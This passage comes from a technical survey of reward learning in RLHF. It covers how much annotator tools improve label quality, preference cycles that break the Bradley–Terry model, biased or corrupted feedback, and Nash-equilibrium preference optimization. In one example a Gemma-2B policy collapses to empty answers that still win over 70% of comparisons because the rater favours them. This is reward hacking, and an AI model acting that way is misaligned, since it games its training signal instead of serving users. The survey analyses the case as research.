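The measurements with human raters are more informative about the quality of labels than about their number. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had the same annotators label three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels improved an existing reward model by 0.4 points. When they could also use search engines and language models to check the answers, their labels improved it by 3.2 points. Before this labelling, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from the unaided labels could be zero. If this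 result holds more widely, giving annotators better tools may help more than a better rule for choosing pairs.

Live experiments on how to choose pairs are rarer. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people who use reinforcement learning in their work selected comparisons through an interactive display, and the developers counted the participants' answers and mistakes. In simulations with a fixed number of preferences, the interactive method led to higher rewards than ordinary pairwise queries. The learners were agents in simulated environments rather than language models.

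### Which predictions the experiments test

The experiments support the prediction that a reward model needs comparisons of responses from the current policy. Online collection beat offline training in separate studies by Asghari, Liu, Lanchantin and their colleagues, which used different models, tasks and sources of labels.

These experiments only partly test the prediction that retraining each time the data doubles is nearly as good as retraining constantly. Starting from a batch of 64, a learner on that schedule would retrain only eight times before passing 20,000 labels, whereas the online method of Asghari and colleagues makes about 312 updates. None of the experiments tried a doubling schedule, although it would be easy to add.

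The bounds on active querying also remain largely untested. These bounds assume a learner that can choose not to request a label, but Asghari and colleagues request one for every prompt in the batch and leave the choice of prompts to future work. The rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* skips prompts based on the randomness of the policy's responses rather than uncertainty about their reward. The main comparisons vary how labels are collected but not the KL penalty, the reward range or the number of features, so they can't show whether label counts grow with these quantities as the bounds do.

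Three runs per setting are also too few to check a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − delta. If training failed 30% of the time, all three runs would still succeed about a third of the time.

Some failures in these experiments would count as successes in the theorems, which treat the rater's preferences as the true reward. In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver reward model, the average response was 206 characters long at the start, but by step 500 the model answered all 16 test prompts with an empty string. Its win rate was above 70% because the rater preferred the empty responses.

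## What if people do not follow the assumed preference model?

The error bounds for reward models assume realizability, which means that the class of candidate functions contains the true one. The first step of their proofs relies on this assumption because it compares every wrong candidate with the true function. If the true function is missing from the class, the selected candidate only has to do better than other wrong candidates.

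Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, identify the candidate that wins in the long run. Whatever people's preferences are, the average Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

average of KL(p* ‖ p̂) over the compared pairs,

where p* is the true probability of a preference and p̂ the fitted one. With enough labels, the fit converges to the function in the class that is nearest to people's preferences, weighting each pair by how often people compare it. More queries locate that function more precisely but leave its distance from the truth unchanged.

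### Three responses in a cycle

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this example to show why no reward function can fit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of each preference equal a reward gap, and the gaps around a cycle must cancel:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0.

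Here each log-odds is log 2, so the sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08.

If people compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Its squared error in probability is (1/6)², or 0.028. With a million candidates and delta = 0.05, the realizable bound of log(N/delta)/n falls below 0.028 after about 600 labels, but the actual error stays at 0.028 however many labels people provide.

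The fit also depends on which pairs people compare. If they never compare C with A, the fitted model matches the other two preferences exactly and ranks A first, but it predicts that people prefer A to C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. Leaving out the comparison between A and B puts B first, and leaving out the one between B and C puts C first. Two online training runs that compare different pairs could therefore end with different reward models, even with unlimited labels.

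Cycles can arise even if every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of them then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Dong and colleagues also find that richer features reduce the loss from treating different responses as identical, but expose more cycles. In their experiments, the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Adding features cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because a reward function can ignore them, so this result must come from how the reward function was fitted.

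*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) tested for cycles in about 15,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Giving each of 32 models a single score left 4.2% of the squared log-odds unexplained, while sampling noise alone would leave 2.5% on average (p = 0.008). After a rough correction for noise, the misfit is about 0.0013 bits per comparison, around one-sixtieth of that in the three-response cycle. The evidence is weaker if ties count as half a win for each side. The test also pools votes across many prompts and people, so cycles on individual prompts could be larger.

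Even a perfect Bradley–Terry fit doesn't guarantee a useful reward. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly if the winning and losing responses to each prompt come independently from two fixed sources. The reward is then the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the winning source and its probability under the losing source. The label-free dataset of Melikidze and colleagues fits this description, since the large model's response always won. A reward model trained on it learns to tell which model wrote a response, which may explain its poor results.

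### Bias on a few prompts

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, asks how much harm unreliable feedback does if it affects only a fraction alpha of prompts. There are two possible worlds, which disagree about the better response on those prompts and agree everywhere else. A learner that picks the policy for the wrong world loses gamma in average reward. In this paper, epsilon is the size of the bias: a label on an affected prompt favours one particular response with probability 1/2 + epsilon in one world and 1/2 − epsilon in the other. Other labels are coin flips. After n queries, on at least one of the worlds,

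expected loss ≥ (gamma/4) × exp(−n × alpha × kappa), where kappa = 4 epsilon × atanh(2 epsilon).

Kappa is the KL divergence between the two worlds' label distributions on an affected prompt, and only a fraction alpha of queries provide that information. With alpha = 0.01 and epsilon = 0.1, kappa is 0.081 and the exponent is about 0.0008 per query. The bound halves about every 850 queries and takes about 4,000 queries to fall to 1% of gamma.

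The calculation applies when labels favour the better response only 60% of the time in both worlds. The paper's own definition of bias is harsher, because labels in one world favour the *worse* response 60% of the time. Since the better response also differs between the worlds, both produce the same labels, and no number of queries can distinguish them. The lower bound still holds, but it falls towards zero while the actual loss does not.

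With honest labels, knowing which prompts are affected greatly reduces the number of labels needed. Gaikwad's learner queries only those prompts and takes a majority vote. To reduce the expected loss to 1% of gamma, it needs 230 labels, but it must search about 23,000 prompts to find enough affected ones. A majority vote over all prompts would need about 2.3 million labels, because the coin flips on unaffected prompts dilute the average shift from 0.1 to 0.001.

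This is a strong assumption, since a developer who knew where human feedback was unreliable would already have solved much of the problem. Small mistakes in identifying the prompts also increase the number of labels needed. If a detector finds every affected prompt but also flags 5% of the others, only 17% of the flagged prompts are affected, and the vote needs about 8,000 labels. If people systematically favour the worse response, even a developer with a perfect detector needs some answers that another source, such as an expert audit, has shown to be right.

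### Fitting preferences without a reward

A general preference model can represent cycles because it predicts a probability for each pair without scoring the responses individually. With a cycle, there may be no best response, so the learner looks for a policy that no other policy beats, called a Nash equilibrium. With KL regularisation, each policy's win rate includes a penalty for its own departure from the reference policy.

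In the cycle above, if the reference policy is uniform, the equilibrium policy produces each response a third of the time. A reward model that scores all three equally gives the same policy, so its error does no harm. But suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 60%. If people compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by average win rate and puts A first, even though people usually prefer C to A. Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy produces C two thirds of the time and A and B a sixth of the time each.

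Ye and colleagues measure a policy's shortfall by how far its regularised win rate can fall below 50% against the strongest opponent. For a fixed dataset and a pessimistic learner, they bound it by

4 × √(2 × C × log(N/delta) / n),

where N now counts preference functions and C is a coverage coefficient. With a million functions, delta = 0.05 and C = 1, a shortfall of 0.1 takes about 54,000 labels. As with SE-POPO, working with win rates avoids an exponential in the reward range. But the data must cover the equilibrium policy paired with every possible opponent, so good coverage of the best responses is not enough.

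Their online algorithm collects labels in batches. One policy plays the equilibrium for the current fit, and the other is chosen to make the comparison between them as uncertain as possible. If d is the eluder coefficient, a relative of the eluder dimension, the algorithm needs about T = 2d batches, each with

18 × T × log(2TN/delta) / epsilon²

labels, where epsilon is again the accepted error. With d = 10 and epsilon = 0.1, that is 20 batches of about 740,000 labels, or 15 million in total. The theorem guarantees only that one of the 20 policies is good, so the developer needs further labels to find it.

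These guarantees still assume realizability, now for the preference function. A general preference model uses a larger function class, which makes the assumption easier to satisfy, but the error floor remains if the assumption fails. Ye and colleagues found that a preference model built on Llama-3-8B was right on 94.8% of reasoning comparisons in a standard benchmark, against 87.8% for a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same data. The two models scored similarly on the other categories. The preference model reads both responses side by side, which may explain the gain better than its ability to represent cyclic preferences.

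### Exploration without a reward

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that simply comparing the current policy's own responses can fail here too. In its example, the standard iterative method stays a constant distance from equilibrium until the number of samples reaches the order of exp(1/(4 × beta)). At least half the time, it is still that far away after 33,000 samples at beta = 0.02, and after 9 billion at beta = 0.01.

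Nan and colleagues' algorithm, ENPO, avoids the exponential factor by choosing opponents that expose poorly measured comparisons. Its regret grows like √T, where T is the number of training rounds rather than queries. In round t, the algorithm compares every response it has stored with t new ones, which takes about t³ queries. A run of 100 rounds uses about 26 million queries. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds and about 256 times as many queries, whereas the method of Ye and colleagues needs only four times as many queries. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to reduce the batch size.

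A second version, BENPO, has regret of order d × log(TN/delta)/beta, where d is again an eluder coefficient. The regret grows only logarithmically with T, but the learner must be able to solve the whole game for any fitted preference function.

Greedy sampling also works under stronger assumptions. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models the preference between two responses with feature lists φ₁ and φ₂ as σ(φ₁ᵀ Θ φ₂), where swapping the responses flips the sign of φ₁ᵀ Θ φ₂. Two features are enough to represent the three-response cycle, by placing the responses at equal angles around a circle. The regret of greedy sampling is at most of order eta × d⁴ × (log T)² / C_min, where d is the number of features and C_min measures how well the available responses cover them. This bound holds for many penalties besides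 KL and has no exponential factor in eta, but with 4,096 features d⁴ is about 3 × 10¹⁴. Exploring first and then committing to one policy gives a bound with no explicit factor of d, but it grows like √T and depends more heavily on C_min.

Nan and colleagues also tested a simplified version of ENPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds. Its best setting won 58.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 53.7% for the best setting of the standard iterative method and 47.1% for XPO. At the default step size, the standard method was slightly ahead. A scalar reward model supplied the training labels, so the experiment tests exploration and stability but gives little evidence of how ENPO performs when preferences form cycles.

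### Small misfits and corrupted labels

A slightly wrong reward class can add a fixed amount to SquareCB's regret per round, as described earlier. Qin and Zhang prove a similar result for OE2D, with numerical rewards between 0 and 1. If some function in the class is within √B of the true reward everywhere, the regret is, up to logarithms, of order

√(T × D × log N) + T × √(B × D),

where D is the number of responses if their rewards are unrelated. With 16 responses and an error of 0.01, the second term adds 0.04 per round, however long training lasts. It overtakes the first after about log(N/delta)/B rounds, or 170,000 with the usual million candidates. Beyond that point, a better reward class helps more than additional labels.

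If an adversary corrupts the feedback in at most C rounds, the regret is of order √(T × D × (C + log N)). Over 100,000 rounds with 16 responses, the bound per round is about 0.05 without corruption and 0.40 if the adversary corrupts 1% of rounds. Longer training doesn't improve the 0.40 bound if the corrupted share stays the same. Neither result covers comparisons, and in both, the learner sets how much it explores based on the size of the misfit or the number of corrupted rounds, which a developer would rarely know.

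Random mistakes do less harm than an adversary's, but they also break the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose raters press the wrong button 10% of the time. A reward gap of 2.5 then looks like 1.65, and a gap of 5 looks like 2.1. If A is 2.5 above B and B is 2.5 above C, the two smaller gaps appear to add up to 3.3, but A appears to be only 2.1 above C, so no reward function fits all three pairs.

### Raters who miss the difference

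Raters easily notice some differences between answers, such as rudeness, but have to work to find others, such as a subtle factual error. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a preference equal the true reward gap multiplied by the rater's attention, plus a default tendency such as favouring the first answer. With no default tendency, attention that is the same for every pair only rescales the reward, but attention that varies between pairs can change the ranking.

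In one of Xing's examples, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Raters notice most of what separates B from C but little of what makes A better, so they prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. Most raters prefer the better response in each pair, yet with equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first because B wins more often in total. A general preference model would choose A, which beats both alternatives, but it could not correct a default strong enough to make most raters prefer the worse response.

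Low attention also raises the number of labels needed. To tell which of two responses is better with at most a 5% chance of error, a learner needs at least 4 labels if the gap between them is 1 and attention is full. At a tenth of that attention, it needs at least 325. In general, the number of labels needed is on the order of 1/(attention² × gap²).

We can't tell from the labels alone whether two responses are close in quality or raters are missing the difference. A reward gap of 0.1 with full attention and a reward gap of 1 with a tenth of the attention both give a 52.5% preference. Choosing informative pairs therefore can't make up for raters who miss important differences. Better tools for annotators might, as the labelling experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests.

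Response times might help separate the two cases. Xing analysed an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The label carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, and the response time carried 0.035 bits. Sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold between people. Judging angles is much simpler than judging long answers, where a quick response could mean that the difference was obvious or that the rater never looked for it.
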